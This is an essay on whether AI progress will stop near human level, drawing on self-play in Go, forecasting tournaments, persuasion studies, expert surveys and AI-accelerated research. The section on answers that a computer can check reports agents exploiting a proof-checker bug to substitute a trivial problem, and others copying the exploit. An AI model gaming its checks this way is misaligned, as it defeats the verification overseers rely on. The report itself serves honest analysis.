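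In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed how much averaging can improve accuracy when errors are independent. They invented a large set of facts and simulated 100 experts, each of whom was right about only 20% of them. A model trained on the experts' writing answered over 80% of questions correctly, because the wrong answers were scattered and the right one was usually the most common.

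They describe two other ways a model can outperform its teachers. If people write mostly about what they know, a model can learn law from lawyers and cryptography from cryptographers, and end up knowing about more subjects than any of them. It may also combine facts from different people. If one expert knows who founded a company and another knows where that person was born, the model could work out where the company's founder was born, which neither expert could do alone.

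These methods can make a model better than the individuals it learned from, but a chess rating of 1500 is still a thousand points below a grandmaster's. Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that everybody makes, and Zhang and colleagues warn that their results aren't evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't devise.

### Go without human games

Google DeepMind tested this more directly by removing human examples from training. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 had first learned from human games. AlphaGo Zero, announced in 2017, learned only through *self-play*, in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself.

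AlphaGo Zero began with random moves. In each position, its neural network suggested promising moves, and a search looked ahead to see where they led. The search usually found a better move than the network's first suggestion. The network then trained to predict the search's choice and the winner of the game. This improved its suggestions, which made the next search stronger. In a sense AlphaGo Zero also learned by imitation, but it imitated a slightly stronger version of itself, and the rules of Go determined who had won.

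| Version | Learned from | Practice | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | Human games, then its own | 30 million games over several months | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero after three days | Its own games | 4.9 million games | Over 4,000 |
| Larger AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | Its own games | 40 days | 5,185 |

The numbers of practice games come from Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*. AlphaGo Zero passed the older version's rating in 36 hours and then beat it 100–0, using four processors to the older version's 48. According to the World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017), Ke Jie, the best human player, was rated about 3,700. AlphaGo Zero's final rating was almost 1,500 points higher, which implies that he would win about one game in 5,000. However, as with chess engines, ratings from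 games between programs are a poor guide to games against people.

The two versions differed in more than whether they learned from human games. Science News' *The newest AlphaGo mastered the game with no human input* explains that the older program looked ahead during matches but not during training. Better training methods may therefore account for much of the gap. A Science magazine article, reproduced as *computer program can beat humans go no human instruction*, describes a fairer comparison. When the researchers trained AlphaGo Zero itself on human games, it learned faster at first but ended up weaker than when it learned without them.

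DeepMind then applied the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes the resulting program, AlphaZero, as using no knowledge of the games beyond their rules. For Go, chess and shogi, people supplied the rules and a definition of winning but no examples of good play.

### Answers that a computer can check

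Mathematics and programming are more like Go than tax advice is, because a computer can often check the result. Developers give a model a problem and let it try many times. A checker compares the final number with a known answer, runs the code against tests, or verifies each step of a proof. Training then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. The reward depends on whether the answer is right, so training no longer penalizes the model for doing better than the people whose text it was trained on.

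A model can learn even from rare successes. If it solves a problem once in a hundred attempts on average, it has a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 300 attempts. After training on the successes, it may solve the problem one time in ten and begin to solve harder ones. If it never succeeds, it has nothing to learn from, so developers need problems just beyond what it can reliably solve.

Developers also have a practical reason to train this way. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade, and evidence that models trained naively on their own output stop improving or get worse. Training on a model's best attempts avoids some of that decline. Genewein and colleagues also report that over the past year the later stages of training, which often use artificial tasks with automatic rewards, have begun to use as much computing power as text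 prediction, or more.

The proofs AI produced in 2026 suggest that human examples don't set the limit in mathematics, since nobody could have written those proofs for a model to copy. Humphries (2026), in *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, points out that human experts had yet to understand the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, although a computer can check it. We can't tell from the proofs alone how much came from training on checkable answers and how much from searching for longer. But the historian Benjamin Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, reports a similar pattern in his own field, where models do best on problems whose solutions people can clearly prove or disprove.

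Checking needs to be most accurate on the hardest problems, where few attempts are right. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also accepts 2% of wrong ones. If half of a model's attempts are right, 98% of the accepted answers are right. If only one attempt in a thousand is right, about 95% of the accepted answers are wrong, and training on them mostly teaches the model to produce wrong answers that the checker accepts.

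Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick, while some objected and tried to alert the organisers. A proof checker is about as exact as any check can be, so we should expect more trouble with essays, business plans or legal advice.

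When answers can't be checked exactly, people can mark them. They can often recognise work that is better than their own, just as a mediocre chess player can follow a grandmaster's explanation. But when they can't tell a good answer from one that is only persuasive, training rewards both. Genewein and colleagues warn that progress could stall for lack of fast and reliable feedback on general ability above the human level, a difficulty they call the *Evaluation Problem*. They suggest using AI to create tests, or giving systems open-ended goals such as scientific progress, but results from such goals arrive slowly.

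In the tax office, training could easily improve the program's arithmetic and its knowledge of the written law. It would be much harder to improve its judgement about whether a client is leaving something out, because the office may never find out which clients were.

### The abstraction barrier

AI trained mainly on human ideas may be unable to form new ones, a deeper limit that better checking wouldn't remove. Genewein and colleagues call this hypothesis the *abstraction barrier*. Their co-author Alexander Lerchner argues that computation only manipulates symbols, and that something with experience of the world must first connect those symbols to physical reality. People developed concepts such as force and causality over a very long time from what they saw and did, whereas models get them ready-made from text. If he is right, models are improving rapidly on tests because they are mastering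 what people already understand, and their progress may slow beyond that point.

Genewein and colleagues illustrate the hypothesis with a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on as much text as it gets now, but with only the scientific knowledge that existed before Newton. They think it highly unlikely that the model could work out general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without the concepts of calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

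A model trained only on what people knew in Newton's time probably couldn't work out Einstein's physics, but no person of that time could have either. Getting from Newton to Einstein took more than two centuries, many scientists and a great many new measurements. If the model failed, that would show it couldn't replace all of them, which is a much higher standard than matching one person.

AlphaGo Zero is evidence against the broadest form of the barrier. It started without any human ideas about strategy, rediscovered many of them, and found others that people hadn't known. But Go is a tiny domain, and people had already defined the board and the goal. Genewein and colleagues distinguish exploring an existing set of ideas from creating a new one, as quantum theory did. They argue that AI's achievements so far, including its new theorems, are mostly exploration.

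They also suggest two ways around the barrier. AI might learn new concepts directly from sensors and from its own experiments, though progress might then slow to the pace of laboratory science, because AI would have to wait for processes such as chemical reactions to finish. A large group of AI systems might also achieve more than any one of them, even if each stayed at about human level.

### Testing models on old books

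Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a fairer test than the one with pre-Newtonian science. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it discovers general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose a more general version, in which a committee of experts chooses a historical breakthrough and the AI gets only knowledge from before that breakthrough.

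Several people have tried something similar this year. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of a Nature article, describes a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla gave it experimental findings such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, along with the thought experiment about a lift that helped Einstein towards general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. It mostly failed, producing plausible-sounding physics that showed no understanding of how the phenomena were related.

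This failure is weak evidence for a barrier, because the model is tiny. *GPT-1905*, a version trained on slightly later text, has 3.29 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and learned from about 40 billion *tokens*, the word fragments that models read. Genewein and colleagues mention models with a trillion parameters and text collections of three trillion tokens. The thought experiment assumes that old text is as plentiful as modern text, but nobody has yet collected nearly that much.

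A larger model, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). It has a different problem, which is that it sometimes correctly answers questions about the 1950s. Old documents often carry wrong dates, and modern material gets mixed in when libraries scan them. If such a model did discover relativity, we would have to check whether its training text already described the theory. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests for such leaks by asking models about 2,344 historical events, but it warns that the test works only on models that can recall events from before their cutoff, because a model that remembers very little will seem to have no leaks.

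In another experiment, Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues trained a model on simulated planets instead of old books. The planets obeyed Newton's laws, and the researchers looked for the law of gravitation in what the model had learned. They found a different law for each planetary system, and every one was wrong. So a model can learn useful patterns in the data without finding the simple rule behind them. But this was a specialised model, and we can't repeat the test fairly with a leading general-purpose one, because its training data already includes Newton's laws.

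Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that the failures have a structural cause. He thinks a language model given Einstein's starting assumptions could plausibly have proved the consequences of general relativity, but that it couldn't have made the leap to those assumptions itself. Einstein had too little data to find them from patterns, and nobody can deduce a starting assumption. Zahavy suggests that models which simulate the physical world might be able to make such leaps. His argument depends heavily on one discovery that almost no human physicist could have made, so even if he is right, AI could still match nearly all physicists.

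In May 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, a result that is harder to classify. The proof drew together ideas already in the mathematical literature, but Mullainathan considers it a real conceptual advance because it also introduced some new, small abstractions. This seems to count against a sharp barrier between recombining old concepts and forming new ones, though small abstractions in mathematics are a much smaller advance than a new theory of gravity.

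*InquiTree* (2026) reports that research agents did worse on problems from papers published after their training data ended, and concludes that they can't yet extend science on their own. But it covers models available in December 2025, and GPT-6 Astra has since solved nearly all of a set of unpublished physics problems. The conclusion is therefore out of date for calculations, though it may still hold for whole research projects.

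*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why discovery might depend on outside checks. It places discoveries among statements that the training data makes plausible but doesn't settle. Some of these statements are false, and the model can't fully separate them from the discoveries without a proof checker or an experiment. The barrier to discovery may therefore be lower in mathematics, where checking is fast, than in physics or medicine.

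### Advantages of being digital

AI could also surpass people without having any better ideas than they do. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that grow as computers improve.

| Advantage | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Speed of input and output | A model can read several books in seconds |
| Speed of thought | More computing power lets it think faster or pursue more lines of thought at once |
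| Memory | It can keep far more in working memory, and has already memorised large parts of the internet |
| Independence from hardware | It can move to a faster or more efficient computer |
| Exact copying | Its owners can copy, pause and restore it, along with everything it has learned |
| Shared experience | Copies can pass on what they learn directly |

An experienced tax adviser takes years to train a successor, and much of what she knows is lost when she retires. If a program reached her level, her office could copy it in an afternoon. If the computing cost of running it fell fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate for a fixed AI workload, the money that runs one copy today would run 1,024 copies in five years.

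However, a thousand copies aren't necessarily much better than one. They can prepare a thousand tax returns at once, but if they all misread the same clause, voting won't correct the mistake. The same limit stopped the chess model trained on players rated up to 1500. Copies with different training or information should do better. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much a group of identical models can gain.

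The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep abstractions partly because they can take in and communicate so little information. A digital machine that can exchange huge amounts of data has less need to compress it into concepts. If so, this ability, listed in the table as an advantage, might make the abstraction barrier worse.

### Why progress is unlikely to stop exactly at human level

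Genewein and colleagues find it implausible that AI would reach human level and then stall exactly there. They think, with low confidence, that progress is more likely either to stop before AGI or to continue fairly smoothly to a weak form of superintelligence. The move from AGI to superintelligence could be fast if AI began to speed up its own development.

Most of the obstacles discussed have no particular connection to human ability. A shortage of money, chips or electricity could stop progress at any level, and it would be a coincidence if that level were ours. Reliance on human data and human concepts, however, is a reason AI might slow down near the human level. But even if individual models stopped there, developers could keep making them faster and running more of them. Progress would stall for long only if that failed too. If we gave individual models a one in three chance of stopping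 near the human level, and gave speed and numbers a one in three chance of failing to take AI further, the chance of both would be one in nine, assuming the two were independent.

Those odds are invented, and the real obstacles may not be independent. If AI can't judge work above the human level, for example, that could limit both individual models and groups of them. The argument also relies on large groups of AI systems being much more capable than their members, which nobody has measured at close to the scale the argument requires.

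The argument is also about AI's overall ability, and individual skills could behave differently. For example, the program's knowledge of tax law could keep improving for as long as a computer can check its answers, while its ability to notice a hidden divorce stalls at about the level of the advisers who mark its work.

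## Tasks in which the best people may already be near the limit

A skill can also stop improving because there is nothing left to gain. A careful person never loses at noughts and crosses, so a perfect program can only draw with her, and its lead would be zero Elo points however much computing power it had. Chess had plenty of room for improvement beyond the best people, since engines are now hundreds of Elo points above the champion. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander measures that gap in pawns. When engines first beat champions, a one-pawn handicap was enough to put people ahead again, but an engine can now give up 2.4 pawns. The best human play is therefore at least that far from perfect.

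Some of the tax office's work can't be done more accurately either. A client with one salary and no deductions has one correct return, and our adviser already gets it right. The program can prepare it faster and more cheaply, but not more accurately. Chance can also limit how accurate a forecast can be. If the tax authority picks one return in fifty for audit by lottery, the best possible estimate of any client's chance of being audited is 2%, and the adviser can make that estimate as well as any machine.

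### Narayanan and Kapoor's two predictions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that chess is unusual. Machines dominate it because people calculate slowly, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this kind of speed is irrelevant to most work. Where it does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the rest. They expect AI to "blow past human performance" in relatively few real-world tasks. They think many other tasks have a high *irreducible error*, which nobody can avoid because the events are partly random, and that people are already close to that limit.

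They predict that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. They concede that both predictions are imprecise, because it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience in a long argument.

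If the best people are already near the limit of what is possible at a task, AI will stay near human level because the task leaves little room for improvement, not because of how AI works. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander calls forecasting a "great test case" and thinks that if AI levels off at the standard of the best forecasters, it may do the same in persuasion and research, at least for a while. That inference seems weak for mathematics, because chance doesn't limit the quality of proofs as it limits the accuracy of forecasts.

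### What a perfect forecaster would score

Researchers usually grade forecasts with the *Brier score*, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Suppose ten events each have an 80% chance of happening, and eight of them do.

| Forecast for every event | Error on each of the eight | Error on each of the two | Brier score |
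|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.18 |

Forecasters get the best score, on average, by giving the true probability. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) calls scores with this property *proper*, since they reward people for reporting what they believe. But the best average score here is 0.16, and if the events are random, greater intelligence can't improve on it. A forecaster who says 70% when the true probability is 80% does only 0.01 worse, so small differences in score can reflect large differences in skill.

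A score of 0.16 is a real limit only if forecasters couldn't find out more about the events. If eight of the events were bound to happen and two were bound not to, someone who discovered the reasons could score zero. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument requires the best forecasters' remaining errors to come from chance rather than ignorance, and we can't tell which from the scores.

A forecaster may also get a low score just because the questions were easy. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares forecasters with someone who ignores the questions and always gives the base rate. If only 5% of the events in a set happen, always answering 5% gives a score of less than 0.05.

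### AI against superforecasters

Superforecasters are people who have consistently predicted events better than others in forecasting tournaments. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that they had a Brier score of 0.096 (lower is better) in early results from the ForecastBench test. The best AI model scored 0.122, even though it could see the crowd's forecasts.

By July 2026 that gap had nearly closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute runs ForecastBench, which takes some questions from data series such as share prices and others from forecasting platforms and *prediction markets*. In these markets people bet on events, and the price serves as a probability. The best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall and ranked above their median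 forecast on the market questions. In preliminary results on the data-series questions, where looking up a lot of data helps, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters.

The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they worked largely alone, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions and update their answers. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions. But the objection matters because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was mainly about teams.

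The forecasting platform Metaculus has run a fairer comparison. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes how ten professional forecasters, the Pros, answered 99 questions in early 2026 on subjects including elections, business and climate. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. Metaculus combined their answers and compared them with the combined answers of ten AI systems, chosen because they had done best on other questions. The AI team's score on a question is

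100 × ln(b/p)

where b is the probability the AI team gave to what actually happened and p is the probability the Pros gave it. A negative average means that the Pros did better. The last column below translates each average into a single case in which the Pros gave 80% to the right outcome.

| Season | AI team's average score | AI forecast if the Pros said 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 71% |
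| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 73% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 67% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 80% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports the latest result. The Pros still led, but chance could easily explain their lead. Four of the ten Pros beat every individual AI system, down from nine of ten in the spring.

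We would expect this if people were near the limit, but also if AI were passing them while still improving. From mid-2025 to spring 2026, the AI team gained about two points a month, and at that pace it would have been several points ahead by the summer. The fact that it wasn't is weak evidence of a plateau, because one season's average is very uncertain. In the spring, the margin of error was 3.6 points either way, and narrowing it to one point would take about 1,300 questions, or thirteen seasons like that one. The Pros may also be improving because of AI, since top forecasters now use it for research.

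### AI against markets

AI has done less well against prediction markets. *The Copier Line* examined 423,396 forecasts on ForecastBench's market questions. Of 527 AI entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price they had been shown, so they would have done better by copying it. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests.

Some entries may have mostly copied market prices. Good Judgment points out that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. It also describes a Financial Times test on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and, according to its own output, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment adds that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions.

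Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has therefore held so far. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, says the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already been falsified or soon will be, which was premature for forecasting. But the forecasting prediction is about elections and other geopolitical events, and most of these comparisons also include questions about business, sport or the weather.

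### How much better a forecaster could be

Alexander discusses a 2010 study, co-written by Daniel Reeves, that supports the idea that the limit is near. Prediction markets did only 3% better than simple statistical models at predicting sports results, and 6% better at predicting box-office revenue. Alexander replies that sport is a special case, because leagues use salary caps and similar rules to keep teams evenly matched. Coin-flip guessing gets a Brier score of 0.25. The sports markets improved on that by 0.04, while the Metaculus Pros improve on it by 0.13, which leaves them about 0.12 from a perfect score. An unknown part of that gap is due to chance.

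Alexander bases his estimate of that part on the size of past improvements in other comparisons. On the scale he uses, Metaculus Pros score about 35 and perfect foresight scores 100. He then asks what probability the best possible AI would assign to an event that will happen, when a market of skilled forecasters gives it 50%.

| If the best possible AI surpassed the best people by as much as... | Its score | Its average forecast |
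|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets surpassed simple models | 56 | 54% |
| The elite team Samotsvety surpassed earlier professionals | 65 | 56% |
| Chess engines surpassed champions | 85 | 62% |

Even a rise from 50% to 54% in the average forecast for events that happen implies a considerable advantage. Suppose the AI forecasts 64% on half of the questions the market puts at 50% and 36% on the other half, and these probabilities are correct. Most of the events that happen come from the first half, so its average forecast for them is 0.64 × 64% + 0.36 × 36%, or about 54%. Its forecast differs from the market's by 14 points on each question, and its Brier score is 0.23 instead of 0.25. *Foresight Arena* similarly predicts an advantage of only about 0.01 to 0.03 over a busy market.

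Alexander gives about a 70% chance that AI will end up far better than the best human forecasters. His estimates don't show that this is possible, because he assumes what is in question, that forecasting has room for another improvement as large as the earlier ones. He also warns that much of the arithmetic is rough.

### Persuasion against skilled opponents

Early comparisons suggested that AI and people were equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled a small number of studies and found a negligible average difference (Hedges' g = 0.02). Results varied a lot with the model, the type of conversation and the subject.

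People may do badly in such studies because they have no reason to try. So Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid people to persuade in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025). Their main experiment had 1,242 participants from the survey site Prolific, who were not chosen for skill. Some took a ten-question quiz while a person or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk them into a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. Quiz takers chose the suggested answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% with a person.

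The results for wrong answers are relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's second prediction, because quiz takers earned money for correct answers and lost out when persuaded to choose wrong ones. Claude talked them into the wrong answer 45.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% for human persuaders. But the quiz takers didn't know they were acting against their interests, and misleading someone about a trivia question is probably much easier than getting her to do something she knows will hurt her. Claude's advantage also faded over repeated interactions.

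A much larger study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with experts. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The table shows how far each group of persuaders moved these ratings, compared with a non-political chat.

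| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Shift in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | £12 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | £24 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | £30 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

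All but the random group competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. In the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their earlier conversations. The coaching may have helped a little, though chance could explain their improvement. In the first two experiments, none of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI average.

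These people were not near the limit of how persuasive a text conversation can be, and slow writing seems to have held them back. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed minds more, and the total number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate ones.

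Narayanan and Kapoor were therefore right that machines win where speed matters, but wrong to assume that speed doesn't matter in persuasion, at least when it is written. Spoken argument and persuasion between people who know each other could be different, since the people in these experiments argued in writing and were strangers to each other.

Changing what people say they believe may not change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that talking to AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition, but that its effects on attitudes did not correlate with its effects on actions. So Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment measured donations. People talked to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.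 Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3p and the canvassers by 6.6p.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to this kind of evidence after an earlier test, which asked people to give up a £20 bonus. They argued that people often donate willingly, so the test doesn't show that AI could talk anyone into something dangerous. A £1 donation is even weaker evidence. Their prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests is still untested where the stakes are high.

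The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which left the AI with a lead of 1.5 points. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

### Small advantages repeated many times

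Even a tiny advantage can matter if a machine can use it often enough. Someone who wins 51% of even bets has about a 54% chance of being ahead after 100 bets, but a 98% chance after 10,000. The founder of one AI forecasting company told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. According to Alexander, this is because good human forecasters can also beat such markets but may need several hours to find and analyse one good bet, while an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week.

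An AI can also be useful without being more accurate than people. Alexander paid $8 for an AI forecast about a project to end the common cold and got it in five minutes. Hiring human superforecasters to answer the same question could take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. If the price of the AI forecast fell fourfold a year, in line with Genewein and colleagues' estimate for computing costs, it would be under a cent in five years. They use the term *Cognitive Industrialization* for a future in which the mental work AI can already do becomes a cheap commodity, even if the best models stop improving.

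Persuasion is harder to scale because people have to agree to listen. AI could hold a million ten-minute conversations in a day, which would take one canvasser about ninety working years, but Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would give up ten minutes outside a paid survey. Profitable trades are limited too. The founder said he couldn't repeat his success on Kalshi because his system had already taken most of the easy profits.

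Defenders of Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that this is an advantage in quantity, not ability. A thousand forecasts as good as the Pros' are worth more than one, but none is more accurate than theirs, and a thousand equally good people could have produced them. Combining more AI systems doesn't necessarily help either. When Wilson combined all 274 in the summer tournament, their score against the Pros fell from −0.26 to −12.08.

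The reply is weaker when a machine can put all that extra work into a single case. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, writes that AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. He used to think AI was far behind people. He now thinks people often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long, and that AI can simply do the analysis. If so, more work per question should eventually produce better forecasts.

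One way to separate quantity from ability is to give people all the time and help they want on one case and see whether the machine still does better. In the Metaculus tournament, the Pros had three days per question and the AI systems had ninety minutes, and the result was close to a tie. So in forecasting, AI's clear advantage is in speed and cost. In persuasion, AI won individual conversations, which is an advantage in ability by this test, even though it came from writing quickly. But the debaters had to type every reply themselves during the conversation, and nobody has tested whether several debaters working together, with prepared answers to paste in, could catch up.

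## Forecasts of the time from human level to far beyond it

Where a task leaves room to outperform the best people, how long AI stays near their level depends on how quickly it keeps improving. No general-purpose system has yet gone all the way from human level to far beyond it, so estimates of how long that will take are forecasts.

### What AI researchers expected

Katja Grace and her colleagues have run the largest surveys of AI researchers. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), they wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading conferences, and 352 replied. They asked respondents to imagine that "high-level machine intelligence" existed, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then estimated the chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of that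 point, and within thirty years. The researchers also asked how likely it was that technological progress worldwide would become dramatically faster, for example ten times as fast.

AI Impacts put the same questions to a new group in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a smaller survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, asked about machines that greatly surpass every person in most professions. The table gives the median answers.

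| Survey | Replies | What follows human-level AI | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 170 | AI far better than everyone in most professions | 10% | 75% |
| Grace, 2016 | 352 | AI vastly better than people in all professions | 10% | 50% |
| Grace, 2016 | 352 | Much faster technological progress | 20% | 80% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | AI vastly better than people in all professions | 10% | 60% |
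| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | Much faster technological progress | 20% | 80% |

So the typical researcher thought AI was unlikely to stay near human level for only a very short time, and thought a stay of more than thirty years quite possible. But the surveys measured from different starting points. Müller and Bostrom asked about the time after AI could do most professions as well as a typical person. Grace asked about the time after AI could do everything better and more cheaply than human workers. She argues that such a system would already be far ahead of people in most skills, so her respondents were estimating a period that begins after much of the progress from human level to far beyond it has already happened.

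The end point in Grace's question is also ambiguous, because "vastly better" could mean vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. If the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls fourfold a year, a machine that only equalled people would be a thousand times cheaper after five years and would arguably qualify. Anyone who expected that trend to last should have given a probability well above 60% for thirty years. Most respondents probably gave a quick impression and didn't work through what the words implied.

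A later survey shows how much wording can matter. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports answers collected from 2,778 researchers in 2023. Their combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not give even odds for every *occupation* until 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the equivalent date in the previous year's survey.

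The 2023 respondents also judged an argument for an intelligence explosion, namely that if AI did nearly all research and development, progress could become more than ten times faster in less than five years. About half gave the argument at least an even chance of being broadly right. These surveys are good evidence that researchers disagree, but only weak evidence of how long the interval will be. The respondents also hadn't seen any of the AI systems of 2026.

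### How AI research could feed on itself

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion began with a machine that already surpassed every human. The same feedback could begin earlier, as soon as AI does a useful share of AI research. More research then gets done each month, so better AI arrives sooner and does still more of the research. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further advance takes more work. Progress speeds up only if AI's contribution to research grows faster than the work each advance requires.

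A small model makes the condition exact. Suppose that AI does all the research, and let A be the amount of research labour it can supply, with its starting level set at 1. The growth rate of A is

g = g0 × A^(s − d)

where g0 is the growth rate at the start, s is how strongly research speeds up as A rises, and d is how strongly the work needed for each further improvement rises. If s is greater than d, growth gets faster. If s is less than d, growth slows, although A never stops rising.

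s depends partly on computing power, because researchers have to test their ideas in experiments. If research speed rises in proportion to labour, s is 1. If labour and computing power matter equally and computing power is fixed, four times the labour only doubles research speed, so s is 0.5. The table compares these two cases, using an invented difficulty of d = 0.75 and a first doubling that takes a year in both.

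| Doubling of A | s = 1 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.1 months | 14.3 months |
| Third | 8.5 months | 17.0 months |
| Fourth | 7.1 months | 20.2 months |
| First ten together | 5.2 years | 24.6 years |

The growth in the left-hand column can't continue forever, because each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many would fit into about 6.3 years. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth and point out that in real systems frictions usually slow it long before it reaches infinity, which gives an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows at what point this slowdown would begin for AI research.

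The feedback matters more for the matching view if more doublings separate an ordinary researcher from the best one. If there are four, AI gets through them in 3.1 years when progress is speeding up and 5.3 years when it is slowing down, which is fairly quick either way. If there are ten, AI takes about five years when progress is speeding up and about twenty-five when it is slowing down.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

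Until recently, arguments about this feedback rested on few measurements. The most direct attempt to measure it is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

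METR measured progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) since October 2025 as in the earlier period, which began in March 2024. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

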